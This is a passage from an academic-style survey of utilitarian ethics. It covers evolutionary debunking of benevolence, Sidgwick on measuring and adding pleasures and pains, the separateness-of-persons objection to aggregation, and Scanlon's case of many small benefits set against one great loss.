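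This answers Crisp well, but it creates a difficulty for universal benevolence. If moral truth made no difference to survival, evolution did not correct our moral reasoning either. De Lazari-Radek and Singer compare moral insight with advanced mathematics, which also goes beyond anything our ancestors needed. But mathematicians can prove their theorems from simpler claims and check each step, whereas universal benevolence is supposed to be self-evident, so it has no comparable proof.

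Hauskeller similarly objects that if reason comes as a package, this explains how we could be able to recognize moral truths, but does not show that we are. Our belief in benevolence might be a by-product of reasoning that evolved for other purposes, and we could explain it fully that way without assuming that it is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that we have to trust reason somewhere, since even an argument about evolution depends on it. That is a fair reply to a general sceptic, but it does not answer an egoist, who also trusts reason.

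Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own account of reason, evolutionary debunking undermines either both egoism and benevolence or neither. Sidgwick arrived at both principles by the same kind of reflection. If reflection can justify a belief whatever its origin, it can justify egoism. If it cannot, someone who trusts benevolence needs another reason to trust it.

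Andes also thinks benevolence is open to debunking. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people usually make moral judgments from immediate emotion and think of reasons afterwards. If this is true of benevolence, our sense that we grasp it by pure reason may be mistaken.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer can still say that origins help to break a tie. If two equally confident witnesses contradict each other, and one would have told the same story whether or not it was true, it is sensible to trust the other more. This use of the argument is more modest than disproving egoism, and it fits de Lazari-Radek and Singer's 2016 reply, where they call their case "persuasive but not decisive". But it works only if benevolence has a better origin than egoism, which Andes disputes.

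### Is pain bad?

Kahane argues that utilitarians would still have a problem even if evolution explained our partiality and did not explain universal benevolence. Universal benevolence requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, but it does not specify what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that without an account of this the principle is "empty of content". They need to add something like the belief that pain is bad, and hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation. In Street's example, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

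The belief that pain is bad therefore fails the third condition. If failing this condition is enough to discredit our partiality, it should also discredit this belief, and Ruth would have no reason to relieve her patients' pain. If the belief is still credible despite its origin, our partiality may be too.

In their 2012 paper, de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution explained every theory of well-being, this would show only that we could not prefer one of them on the ground that it alone escaped debunking. Kahane thinks they misunderstand what debunking does. Suppose the members of a cult disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they all believe in his greatness because someone brainwashed them. They no longer have any reason to think he is great at all, so they should not resume their disagreement as if nothing had happened.

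The evolutionary argument also threatens some theories of well-being more than others. Evolution does not obviously explain the belief that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. If we kept only beliefs without an evolutionary explanation, we might have to promote contemplation impartially and ignore suffering. Kahane doubts that Singer and de Lazari-Radek would accept this. But they could reject it only by appealing to the conviction that suffering must be bad whatever the argument implies, and Singer has spent much of his career criticizing such appeals to intuition.

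Kahane considers several replies and finds that most of them help the partialist equally. A utilitarian can say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but many people would say the same about special concern for their children. Another reply assumes that pain really is bad. Evolution made us think so because pain usually accompanies injury, and the belief happened to be true. But if we may start from our firmest convictions, a parent may start from the conviction that she should put her own child first. Giving up moral realism would protect the belief that pain is bad from Street's challenge, but it would also remove the argument against partiality.

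One reply does seem to favour the utilitarian. Perhaps we know directly that pain is bad, by feeling it, but nobody can learn in this way that her own pain matters more than a stranger's. Kahane answers that knowing what pain feels like is different from knowing that it is bad, and that evolution could still explain the belief that it is bad. His answer is hard to accept about agony, so this is probably the utilitarian's best reply. But it relies on introspection, whereas the 2012 argument relied on our general ability to reason.

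### Crisp changes his mind

Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in his 2006 book *Reasons and the Good*, and in 2016 he still held that egoism was "no more or less" vulnerable to debunking than benevolence. In a paper published in December 2025, he now has doubts about the rationality of self-interest. He came to these doubts by treating both principles as reasons that other reasons can outweigh, and then comparing cases in which nothing else is at stake.

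Crisp tests benevolence by imagining a choice between two acts that involve exactly the same injustice, one of which produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose that one. He tests self-interest by imagining two outcomes that differ only in who benefits, such as you getting 10 and an innocent stranger 5, or the reverse. Most people feel some reason to choose the 10 for themselves, but Crisp is more inclined to explain this feeling away. The total is the same in both outcomes, so the feeling depends entirely on which person is you, and he finds identity a less secure basis for a rational judgment than value. His growing doubts about whether there is a lasting self give him another reason to explain the feeling away.

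The second case isolates the belief that one's own good deserves extra weight, which Kahane thought a debunking argument should target. But the first case supports only a weak form of benevolence. Someone can agree that more happiness is better, other things being equal, and still think that rights or special ties sometimes matter more. Crisp says explicitly that his principle allows this.

Crisp thinks the rational response is to suspend judgment, because equally able and well-informed philosophers disagree about these questions. He therefore does not conclude that de Lazari-Radek and Singer have won the argument either. Sidgwick drew a similar conclusion about disagreement when he set his conditions for certainty. Crisp expects people's views to keep seeming true to them, but he thinks they should stop believing that those views show how things really are unless they have good reason to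 think themselves better judges than those who disagree. He would like philosophers to spend less time trying to convert each other and more time studying how moral beliefs arise and why people disagree about them.

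## Measuring and adding pleasures and pains

The figures for Ruth and her patients depend on the assumption that happiness comes in amounts that can be added and subtracted. Sidgwick said that if it did not, trying to maximize the total would be "a mathematical absurdity".

### Pleasure as Sidgwick defines it

Sidgwick first considers defining pleasure by its effect on the will. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had called pleasure a feeling that we seek to bring into consciousness and keep there, and the psychologist Alexander Bain had identified pleasure and pain with the power to move us to act. Sidgwick objects that this kind of definition is too inexact for measurement, because how strongly a feeling moves us is not proportional to how pleasant or painful it is. Being tickled makes most people struggle to get away, although it hardly hurts. Exciting pleasures can also move us more strongly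 than their pleasantness warrants.

Sidgwick defines pleasure as a feeling that, when intelligent beings experience it, is "at least implicitly apprehended as desirable", or as preferable when they compare it with another feeling. They must find it desirable merely as a feeling, apart from its causes and effects. If a patient is glad to have a painful injection because it will cure her, her gladness is a pleasure, but the pain in her arm is not, because she doesn't find the pain itself desirable.

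This also gives Sidgwick an answer to people who, like Mill, rank pleasures by quality as well as by amount. Someone might prefer an hour with a difficult poem to an hour of a card game that he enjoys more. Sidgwick thinks this person prefers something about the circumstances, such as the use he is making of his mind, rather than the feeling itself. As a feeling, one state can be better than another only by being more pleasant, and only the person who has it knows directly how pleasant it is.

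### The zero point and the total

To add feelings together, Sidgwick needs a scale with a zero, which he calls the hedonistic zero. It is a perfectly neutral feeling, with pleasures above it and pains below. Pain is "the negative quantity of pleasure", so equal amounts of the two cancel out. He does not insist that anyone ever feels exactly neutral, though he thinks we must pass through that state whenever pleasure turns gradually into pain. He denies that it is our normal condition. In his experience, healthy people who are free from pain and irksome work often get moderate pleasure from going about their lives.

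Sidgwick assumes that intensity can be balanced against duration. If one pleasure is three times as intense as another, the weaker one amounts to just as much if it lasts three times as long. He writes no formula, but his account implies this one:

H = Σₚ Σₜ I(p, t) × D(t)

H is total happiness, p stands for each person or animal affected, and t for each stretch of time during which their feelings stay about the same. I is the intensity of the feeling, which is negative for pain, and D is how long it lasts.

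For example, Nadia wants to practise the trumpet for two hours while her neighbour Tom is resting. She would enjoy this at an intensity of 3. Tom would feel displeasure at −2 while she played, then have a mild headache at −1 for another hour. If she read a book instead, she would enjoy the two hours at 1, and Tom would enjoy all three hours of his rest at 1.

| | Nadia | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
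| Practise | 3 × 2 = 6 | (−2 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = −5 | 1 |
| Read | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 |

On these figures Nadia should read, unless one denies that sums across people should decide such things.

The exact position of the zero makes no difference to this choice, because if all these feelings were really one point higher, both totals would rise by 5. But it does matter when an act lengthens or shortens someone's life. An extra year adds to the total if it is slightly above zero and subtracts from it if it is slightly below, so a doctor who misplaces the zero may be wrong about whether keeping a patient alive benefits him.

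### How rough the estimates are

Sidgwick doubts that people can estimate even their own pleasures very precisely. At a good dinner, he says, he often cannot tell which of two dishes or wines he enjoys more. He finds it harder still to compare labour with rest or excitement with tranquillity, and perhaps hardest of all to say how much pleasure would exactly balance a given pain.

At least one of the feelings we compare is usually imagined or remembered, and our mood affects how we imagine it. People underrate the pleasure of food when they are full and exaggerate it when they are hungry. Philosophers have often recommended judging when calm, but Sidgwick replies that a calm person is likely to underrate pleasures that depend on enthusiasm. Memory is also selective. Sidgwick could recall the discomfort of waiting to be seasick much more easily than the nausea, though he knew he had judged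 the nausea far worse at the time. People also change, so even a careful estimate of a girl's pleasures would be of little use to her as a young woman.

Sidgwick even admits that experience cannot verify that each feeling has a definite degree. To check, we would have to feel two things together exactly as we felt them separately. He keeps the assumption because reflection on experience strongly suggests it and nothing in experience contradicts it.

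These doubts seriously reduced Sidgwick's confidence in the method, but he still relied on such comparisons in practice. We can trace the causes of some errors and allow for them, and we can estimate the same kind of pleasure several times, in different moods, and take an average. He had also looked for a substitute and found nothing satisfactory. Popular opinion about the sources of happiness was too confused to follow, and he could not show that people would do better by aiming at some physical or psychological condition of happiness that scientists could identify.

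Rough estimates are good enough when the difference is large. Ruth does not need to know whether her patients would gain 450 or 500 to know that they would gain far more than she would lose. But rough estimates cannot support a verdict as close as the 7 to 6 in favour of paving the shared yard.

### Remembering pain

Averaging several estimates doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same direction. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) found an error of this kind in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C. The longer trial thus added half a minute of milder pain to the same minute of cold. The researchers varied which trial came first and which hand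 each student used.

During both trials, the students reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. It then fell by 2.65 points in the last part of the long trial, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 in a second experiment without the continuous ratings.

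The researchers explain this by how people judge past episodes. The average of an episode's worst and last moments predicts these judgments fairly well, while its duration has little effect. Consider someone whose discomfort stays at 8 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 6. Adding up the discomfort second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one, but the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one. Consistent with this explanation, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points chose the long trial, while the remaining 11 students in the experiment split almost evenly.

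Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge when they chose. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after the first minute. They also describe an earlier study in which colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel, took between 4 and 69 minutes, and their duration had no significant effect on how bad patients later judged them to be.

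This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure happiness by asking people afterwards how happy they were, because their answers could make an hour of pain look no worse than five minutes of it. A utilitarian should instead ask people how they feel at the time, and record separately how long the feeling lasts. Sidgwick's definition supports this method, because he treats each person's judgment of a feeling as final only while they are having it.

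Memories still matter, because they cause further feelings. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may prolong a painful procedure with a milder ending so that patients remember it less badly. Few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a memory, but most of those who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one again. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. A hedonist, at least, can weigh the extra pain against any dread it saves the patient later and the chance that a better memory will bring her back for an examination she needs. If the memory has no such effects, the doctor should not prolong the procedure.

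### Other people's feelings

Even if Nadia and Tom each report their feelings perfectly, one of Tom's units may not equal one of Nadia's. If all his feelings were only a quarter as strong as the table assumes, he would still truthfully report that the noise was twice as bad as the headache. But practising would give a total of 4.75 and reading only 2.75, so Nadia should practise. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle how strong one person's feelings are compared with another's, because nobody can look into another person's mind and measure them.

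Sidgwick recognized that it is difficult to compare different people's pleasures. Plato had argued that the philosopher's life is more pleasant than the sensualist's, since the philosopher has tried both kinds of pleasure and prefers his own. Sidgwick replies that the philosopher may have a weak capacity for sensual enjoyment, while the sensualist may be unable to get more than "a thin shadow" of the philosopher's delight. When we learn from other people's experience, we assume that they are like us. This is never exactly true, and we never know exactly how much they differ from us.

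Our evidence about other people's feelings comes from how they behave, what is happening in their bodies, and the fact that they are built much as we are. Someone who rejected all comparisons between different people's feelings could not even say that an agonizing shock hurts a stranger more than a twinge in the leg hurts you. Any moral theory that tells us to help the person who is suffering most needs these comparisons too. Sidgwick argues similarly that, although animals' feelings are even harder to compare with ours, this is no more of a problem for utilitarians than for other moralists who refuse to ignore animals altogether.

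This answers the complete sceptic, but utilitarians need more information than most of their rivals. We only have to rank people's pains to help whoever is in the worst pain, but to compare one person's severe pain with the mild pains of fifty others, we have to know roughly how many times worse the severe pain is than each mild one.

### What pleasures have in common

Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, describe a minute in which you feel a tender caress, taste chocolate ice cream and smell your favourite rose. Many philosophers say that however carefully you attend to these experiences, you will not find a further, shared feeling that makes them all pleasant. If so, it is unclear what a greater pleasure has more of.

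Sidgwick looked for a quality that all pleasures share, as sweet things share sweetness, and could find only that we apprehend them all as desirable. On his view, a greater pleasure is therefore one that seems more desirable as a feeling. His contemporaries T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley objected that this makes hedonism empty, since it would amount only to the claim that desirable feelings are desirable. Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, answers that a feeling can appear desirable without being so. The Stoics, for example, could agree that pleasure appears desirable but insist that this is an illusion. Shaver admits that Sidgwick sometimes confuses appearing desirable with being desirable.

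Shaver also thinks the definition explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, since one appears desirable and the other undesirable. If they were simply two distinctive feelings, they would be no more opposed than the tastes of coffee and apples.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer agreed in their book that no single sensation is common to all pleasures. They relied on the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, who describe pleasure as a "hedonic gloss" that brain systems add to our sensations. The pleasures of ice cream and of a rose feel quite different, but both have the gloss. Crisp replied that Berridge and Kringelbach should be read as denying only that pleasure is merely a sensation, so the gloss may itself be a single type of feeling.

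Singer and de Lazari-Radek conceded in 2016 that he may be right. This would solve the problem of the missing common quality, but they saw that it raises another. If the gloss is one particular feeling, as sweetness is one particular taste, hedonists must explain why only this feeling is good in itself. They must also hold that it is good even for people who do not want it. If the gloss is instead whatever feeling we desire for its own sake, pleasure is again defined by desire. They left the problem open, and de Lazari-Radek was doing further research on it at the time.

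Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. You would feel that you were raising children or writing a great novel, without knowing that none of it was real. Most people say they would not plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. A hedonist can reply that they may distrust the machine or be attached to the life they already have, and that they might be equally reluctant to leave if they learned they had been in it all along. This explains some refusals, but a mother may refuse simply because she wants to raise her actual children. Her objection is to counting only pleasure as good, and someone who accepts it can still add up goods by including real relationships in the total.

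### One scale or two

The totals so far were calculated by subtracting pain from pleasure, as if both were measured in the same unit. If they are not, hedonists have to weigh them by judgment, which is why Crisp compared hedonists with Ross. Singer and de Lazari-Radek would have agreed with Sidgwick when they wrote their book that pleasure and pain are points on one scale. The philosopher Adam Shriver's work on the neuroscience of pleasure and pain later made them doubt this.

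Shriver argues in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* that pleasure and pain are different types of experience. Some patients with damage to certain brain areas, including part of the anterior cingulate cortex, still feel pain but say that it no longer bothers them. Other areas are crucial for pleasure. For example, people and animals with damage to the ventral pallidum seem unable to enjoy anything.

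Shriver's main argument is that suffering always involves some desire for it to stop, whereas pleasure can occur without desire, and desire without pleasure. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still made the facial expressions of pleasure when given sugar solution, but they were no longer motivated to consume it. Rats on amphetamines frantically pressed a lever for sugar pellets that they did not seem to enjoy any more than before. In other experiments, people chose solutions containing small amounts of morphine over salt water, although they reported no extra pleasure. Shriver thinks that if pleasure and suffering are related to desire so differently, we cannot assume that they contribute to well-being in the same way. He concedes that later findings could undermine this argument.

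The brain evidence does not by itself settle whether pleasure and pain lie on a single scale. Our skin has different nerve endings for warmth and cold, yet temperature is a single scale. But we can check temperature with a thermometer, and no similar instrument shows that a pleasure and a pain are equal in size. Bain and Brady also discuss people who enjoy curries so spicy that they hurt. If the experience is pleasant and unpleasant at once, a single number can record only the balance.

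A hedonist who keeps separate totals for pleasure and pain still needs to know how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. A boat trip might bring 10 units of enjoyment and 4 of seasickness, while a day at home brings 5 of enjoyment and no discomfort. If the two kinds of unit count equally, the trip is better by 6 to 5. If each unit of pain counts one and a half times as much as a unit of pleasure, the trip is worth only 4 and staying at home is better.

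One reply, which Shriver attributes to James Griffin, is to adjust the units. If it takes three units of pleasure to make up for one of pain, we can count those three as one unit. Shriver answers that we would need evidence of a stable rate of exchange between pleasure and pain. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, distinguishes two questions that a single weight would conflate: whether equal quantities of good and bad things affect a person's well-being equally, and whether equal quantities of well-being and ill-being matter equally morally.

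Singer and de Lazari-Radek left open whether Shriver's findings give hedonism two potentially conflicting values, and so whether they could answer Crisp. They may still have some advantage over Ross, because a hedonist might need to decide only once how much pain counts against pleasure, and could then apply that weight everywhere. But she would probably have to choose the weight by intuition, and Shriver points out that strong reactions to threats helped our ancestors survive. Evolution may therefore explain any feeling that pain deserves extra weight, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek distrust other intuitions for the same reason.

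## The objection that adding ignores the separateness of persons

Many philosophers would object to combining Nadia's enjoyment of her trumpet with Tom's displeasure, even if we could measure pleasure and pain perfectly, because neither of them experiences the total.

### Rawls and Nozick

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, traces the mistake to an analogy between a person and a society. A person can reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later, and on this analogy a society may accept losses to some members for greater gains to others. Utilitarians have often imagined an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and fits them into a single system. Rawls objects that this merges many people into one. A society consists of separate people with their own aims, so we have no reason to expect a principle designed for one person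 to suit it. He concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

Rawls takes Sidgwick as his model of a utilitarian, and Sidgwick likens the good of everyone to the good of one person's whole life. But Sidgwick rests benevolence on separate axioms, which someone can accept without imagining humanity as one large person. Rawls says the analogy is the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism, though not the only one, so showing that it fails does not refute the theory.

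Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from a similar contrast. People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, so why shouldn't some people bear burdens that benefit others more? Nozick answers that only individuals exist, and society is not a being that makes the sacrifice and later enjoys the reward. When we use one person to benefit others, "He does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice." Nozick concludes that rights are side constraints, limits on what we may do to people in pursuit of any goal, so we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations elsewhere.

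The contrast is older than either book. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, finds it in Richard Price, who complained in 1758 that a principle of public happiness doesn't distinguish between a single being having more enjoyment than suffering and many people being miserable so that a greater number can be happy. Steuwer's own example is a child with a painful disability, whose parents could move to the city for an arduous treatment, though the child would lose friends and the countryside. If the child's long-term gain is greater than these losses, the parents may go. But if a healthy sibling would bear the losses, the same comparison no longer seems enough to decide whether they may go.

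Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly move even if the healthy child would lose somewhat more than the disabled child would gain. So treating the two cases differently does not always protect the person who loses out, and here it permits a sacrifice that a utilitarian would reject.

Critics make at least three claims about separateness: that a gain to one person cannot compensate another for a loss, that adding treats people as replaceable, and that a sum across lives does not mean what a sum within a life means. A case from Chappell's *Value Receptacles* (2015) helps to test them. Two people have swallowed poison, and there is enough antidote to save only one. Call them Leila and Marcus, and suppose that each would have 40 more happy years if saved.

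### Compensation and taxes

If Leila gets the dose, Marcus dies, and her 40 years do not compensate him. Saving Marcus would likewise leave Leila uncompensated. Lack of compensation therefore cannot make it wrong to save one of them, unless the rescuer should pour the dose away. Nozick could agree, since someone who saves Leila is not using Marcus.

His objection applies if the dose belongs to Marcus. Suppose the poison will kill Leila but give Marcus only a week of fever, and he refuses to part with the dose. Anyone who takes it from him makes him suffer the fever for her benefit.

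In their short introduction to utilitarianism, de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that it is sometimes right to impose a burden on one person to benefit another. In an example they take from Parfit, rescuers find two unconscious people in a collapsed building and can free the first only by pushing aside a block of concrete, which will break the second person's toe. If nobody may ever impose an uncompensated burden, the rescuers must let the first person die. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it would still be right to save the first person if the rescuers had to use the second person's foot to move the block.

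This is a good reply to someone who supports such taxes but rejects all uncompensated losses. It doesn't answer Nozick, who says that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". He compares a man who enjoys sunsets with one who works extra hours to buy cinema tickets. Most people would not force the first man to spend his free time working for the needy, and Nozick asks why they may take the second man's extra earnings for the same purpose.

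Critics who support redistribution also have an answer. Rawls's principles can require sacrifices from the wealthy, but he denies that a greater good for others can justify taking away someone's basic liberties. A critic might likewise take the dose from Marcus if going without it would give him a fever, but not if it would blind him. A utilitarian would take it in both cases, as long as Marcus's loss was smaller than Leila's would otherwise be. The tax example shows that some uncompensated losses are acceptable, but not which ones, or whether the total of gains and losses decides this.

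### Opposing addition without egoism

Sidgwick used the distinction between individuals to defend egoism, and he thought his book had failed because he could not overcome it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore question whether he failed to take it seriously. However, he did not think the distinction limited what we may add together across people.

Critics who use the distinction between persons to object to adding may also end up supporting egoism. If Marcus may keep the dose because saving Leila would not compensate him, then it seems that Ruth may stay at home because helping her patients would not compensate her. On this reasoning, nobody would ever have to make a real sacrifice.

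Nozick can avoid this conclusion by distinguishing between what people ought to do and what others may force them to do. He says that nobody is entitled to force a sacrifice on someone, which is compatible with thinking that Marcus ought to give up the dose freely. Rawls can avoid it by asking what principles people would agree to from a position of equality, where Leila's point of view counts as much as Marcus's, whereas an egoist gives no independent weight to anyone else's point of view.

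A critic can therefore oppose adding without supporting egoism, but only with a further moral premise. Nozick's premise is a right against force, and Rawls's is the equal standing of everyone who makes the agreement. Egoists and utilitarians both accept that people are distinct, but egoists reject these two premises, and utilitarians give everyone's good equal weight. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, similarly argues that the separateness of persons raises the question of how far we may aggregate but does not answer it. He defends adding in some cases but not all.

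On Parfit's view of personal identity, the boundary between lives is less deep, which might seem to weaken both egoism and the objection to adding. Steuwer argues that separateness would still matter morally even if it were unimportant whether we persist as the same person.

### Equal concern and what a sum means

R. M. Hare thought that giving everyone's interests equal weight was the proper way to respect people. In a 1985 reply to J. L. Mackie, he argued that to be concerned for someone is to seek that person's good, so equal concern for everyone means seeking everyone's good equally. In his view, we should treat other people's interests as a prudent person treats her own present and future interests, and we can do this without forgetting that they are other people.

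Hare's reply works well for Leila and Marcus, since it implies that neither death matters more than the other. It is less convincing if Leila would live for 41 more years and Marcus for 40. Equal weight then favours saving Leila. Tossing a coin instead would give both an equal chance of survival and reduce the expected years saved by only half a year. Marcus could reasonably think that the coin toss shows more equal concern for him. Hare explains why someone who adds can care equally about everyone, but he needs another argument to show that equal concern requires adding.

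Other critics question whether different people's suffering can be added up at all. Steuwer discusses an argument from C. S. Lewis's *The Problem of Pain* (1940). If two people have equally bad toothaches, Lewis says, nobody has a toothache that is twice as bad. He concludes that once one person suffers as much as anyone can, the universe contains all the suffering it ever could. Steuwer thinks this goes too far. If the poison causes Leila and Marcus the worst pain a person can feel, Lewis's view implies that curing one of them would not reduce the amount of suffering.

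Lewis's reasoning would also prevent us from adding pains within one life. If Marcus has a toothache on Monday and another on Tuesday, he never feels a pain twice as bad as either. Both pains belong to him, which matters if he accepts one to avoid something worse. But it is hard to see why their belonging to the same person should affect how much pain there is.

An essay in the collection *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies to Nozick that we do not need "the silly idea of a social entity" to compare gains and losses between people. We need only some ordinary beliefs, such as that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm. We can then use a total across lives to judge which outcome is worse, even though the total does not describe anything that anyone feels. These beliefs show that numbers matter when the harms are alike, but not that many small harms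 can outweigh a much larger one.

### Distinct values

In Chappell's version of the poison case, the rescuer, Connie the Consequentialist, notices that total welfare will be the same whoever gets the dose. She therefore feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that this is a serious moral mistake. Connie wants only to maximize total welfare and treats Leila and Marcus as interchangeable means to that end.

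Chappell argues that utilitarians, unlike Connie, can regard Leila's welfare and Marcus's welfare as two distinct things that are good in themselves, and want each for that person's sake. A rescuer with these attitudes would be torn, because she would have equally strong reasons to save each of them. If Leila had more to gain, the rescuer would save her but still regret Marcus's death for his sake. By contrast, someone who invests $5 and gets $10 back has no reason to regret the $5.

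This answers the charge that utilitarians must see people as interchangeable, and it allows adding within a life to differ from adding across lives. Chappell suggests that we may treat our own interests at different times much as we treat money. You can be indifferent about which of your feet gets a massage if both would feel equally good. You can also make trade-offs between people, but you should not feel indifferent about who loses.

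The two rescuers differ in attitude, though, not in what they decide. If Leila would live for 41 years and Marcus for 40, Connie and the more sympathetic rescuer would both save Leila, and the second rescuer's regret may not comfort Marcus much. Chappell grants that critics can still reject the utilitarian verdict. He denies only that weighing one person's welfare against another's means treating either as a mere means.

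Fischer, in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks earlier versions of the objection are too weak because they target parts of consequentialism that its defenders can change. Fischer objects instead to deciding how to act by looking at outcomes. An outcome such as Leila's surviving and Marcus's dying includes more than one person, so it already groups different people together. Chappell's proposal does not avoid this objection, since his rescuer also compares outcomes. But any sensible rescuer has to consider both victims before using the dose. Fischer therefore needs to show that comparing the victims' claims is acceptable but comparing the outcomes is not.

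In a later essay, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that people who refuse to add are the ones who fail to value individuals separately. Suppose the dose could save either Marcus or two small children. Someone who cares about each child independently has two reasons to save them and one to save Marcus. Chappell thinks that if the second child makes no difference to a rescuer, the rescuer does not really care about that child as an individual. He also imagines a man whose only moral wish is for the worst-off position to be as good as possible. This man stops caring about anyone's suffering once he finds someone worse off.

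The argument works against this man, but a critic of adding need not share his view. Steuwer is sceptical of aggregation but wants to limit it, not reject it altogether. He can count both children and still deny that enough trivial benefits to other people would outweigh Marcus's life.

### Replacing one life with another

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer illustrated what troubles the critics. He wrote that on the total version of utilitarianism, it is as if sentient beings were containers for something valuable, and "it does not matter if a receptacle gets broken" as long as the contents can be moved to another without spilling. He accepted a version of this for beings that are not self-conscious. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that has no sense of its own future and had two good years left. If the farmer then hatches another hen that will have two equally good years and would not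 otherwise have existed, Singer thought the killing could be permissible. He later recognized that the same reasoning applies to newborn babies.

Leila and Marcus both already exist, so the choice between them does not test this view. Suppose that Leila is the only victim, and that the money for her dose could pay for fertility treatment. The treatment would lead to the birth of a child who would have exactly as much happiness as Leila would have if she were saved. If only the total matters, saving Leila and creating the child are equally good.

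Chappell suggests that utilitarians can hold that it is bad in itself for death to cut short someone's plans. This would favour Leila, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot accept it while they remain hedonists. They can say, as they do in their short introduction, that happiness is valuable because it is good for individuals, and that we should regret an individual's death even when total happiness is greater.

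McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, examines how Singer tried to avoid treating persons as replaceable when he still thought that satisfying preferences was what mattered. Singer argued that killing someone who wants to go on living frustrates that desire, and that creating someone else with new desires does not make up for this. He compared creating a desire to taking on a debt, since satisfying the desire merely cancels the debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink.

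McMahan replies that if satisfying a desire only brings us back to zero, nobody's life could be worth living, since everyone has some desires that remain unsatisfied. It would then seem wrong to have children. Singer tried to avoid this conclusion by counting happiness as a separate value that can make a new life worth creating. But if a child's happiness can outweigh the frustration of her desires, the happiness of enough new people could also outweigh Leila's desire to live. Singer could prevent this by giving desires absolute priority over happiness, but then it would again be wrong to have children.

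Singer had long argued that hedonism makes persons replaceable and that this was a reason to prefer his earlier theory. McMahan concludes that Singer's move to hedonism "makes no difference" to the view of killing he can consistently hold. That view depends on whether we have a reason to increase welfare by creating new individuals. If we do, persons are in principle replaceable, whether their welfare consists in pleasure or in satisfied desires.

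If we count only effects on individuals who exist or will exist whatever we do, nobody is replaceable on either theory. A new child's happiness would give us no reason to create that child, so it could not make up for Leila's death. But a child's suffering would also give us no reason not to create that child, even if the child's life would be nothing but misery. McMahan and Singer both find this unacceptable. McMahan suggests that Singer may simply assume, as most people do, that hedonistic utilitarianism gives us reasons to create happy individuals. He describes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's discussion of replaceability in their 2014 book as brief and inconclusive.

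McMahan illustrates the difficulty with a choice between saving a 20-year-old who would live to 80 and creating a person who would live to 60. Each option gives someone 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to choose each. He thinks the 20-year-old's interest in living gives us a stronger reason to save her. On his view, this interest is strong partly because of the psychological connections between her present and future selves. These connections are much weaker in a newborn baby, so he accepts that some babies could be replaceable in special circumstances.

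A stronger reason can still be outweighed if the number of new people is large enough. McMahan therefore adds a moral constraint against killing persons, which means giving up utilitarianism. A utilitarian who counts the happiness of possible new people must accept that killing Leila could be right if it were the only way to create enough happy people. Chappell's distinct values would give that utilitarian a reason to regret her death, but enough new lives could still outweigh it.

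## Many small benefits against one great loss

Adding gains across people has its most awkward results when each gain is tiny. T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, gives the best-known case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. His injury won't get worse if we wait an hour for the match to end, but he will be in severe pain the whole time. Most people think we should free him now, without asking how many people are watching.

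A utilitarian has to ask how many viewers there are. Suppose Jones's hour of pain comes to 6,000 units and each viewer would lose 2 units of pleasure if we rescued him. With 3,000 viewers the two sides are equal, and with one more it is better to leave Jones where he is. Giving severe pain extra weight would only raise the number of viewers needed.

| Weight on Jones's pain | Viewers needed to outweigh it |
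|---|---|
| 1 | 3,001 |
| 100 | 300,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000,001 |

Suppose the great loss has size L and weight w, and each small benefit has size s. The small benefits together outweigh the loss once there are more than wL/s of them, which is a finite number if w is finite. To protect Jones however large the audience is, we have to either give his pain infinite weight or stop adding benefits across people.

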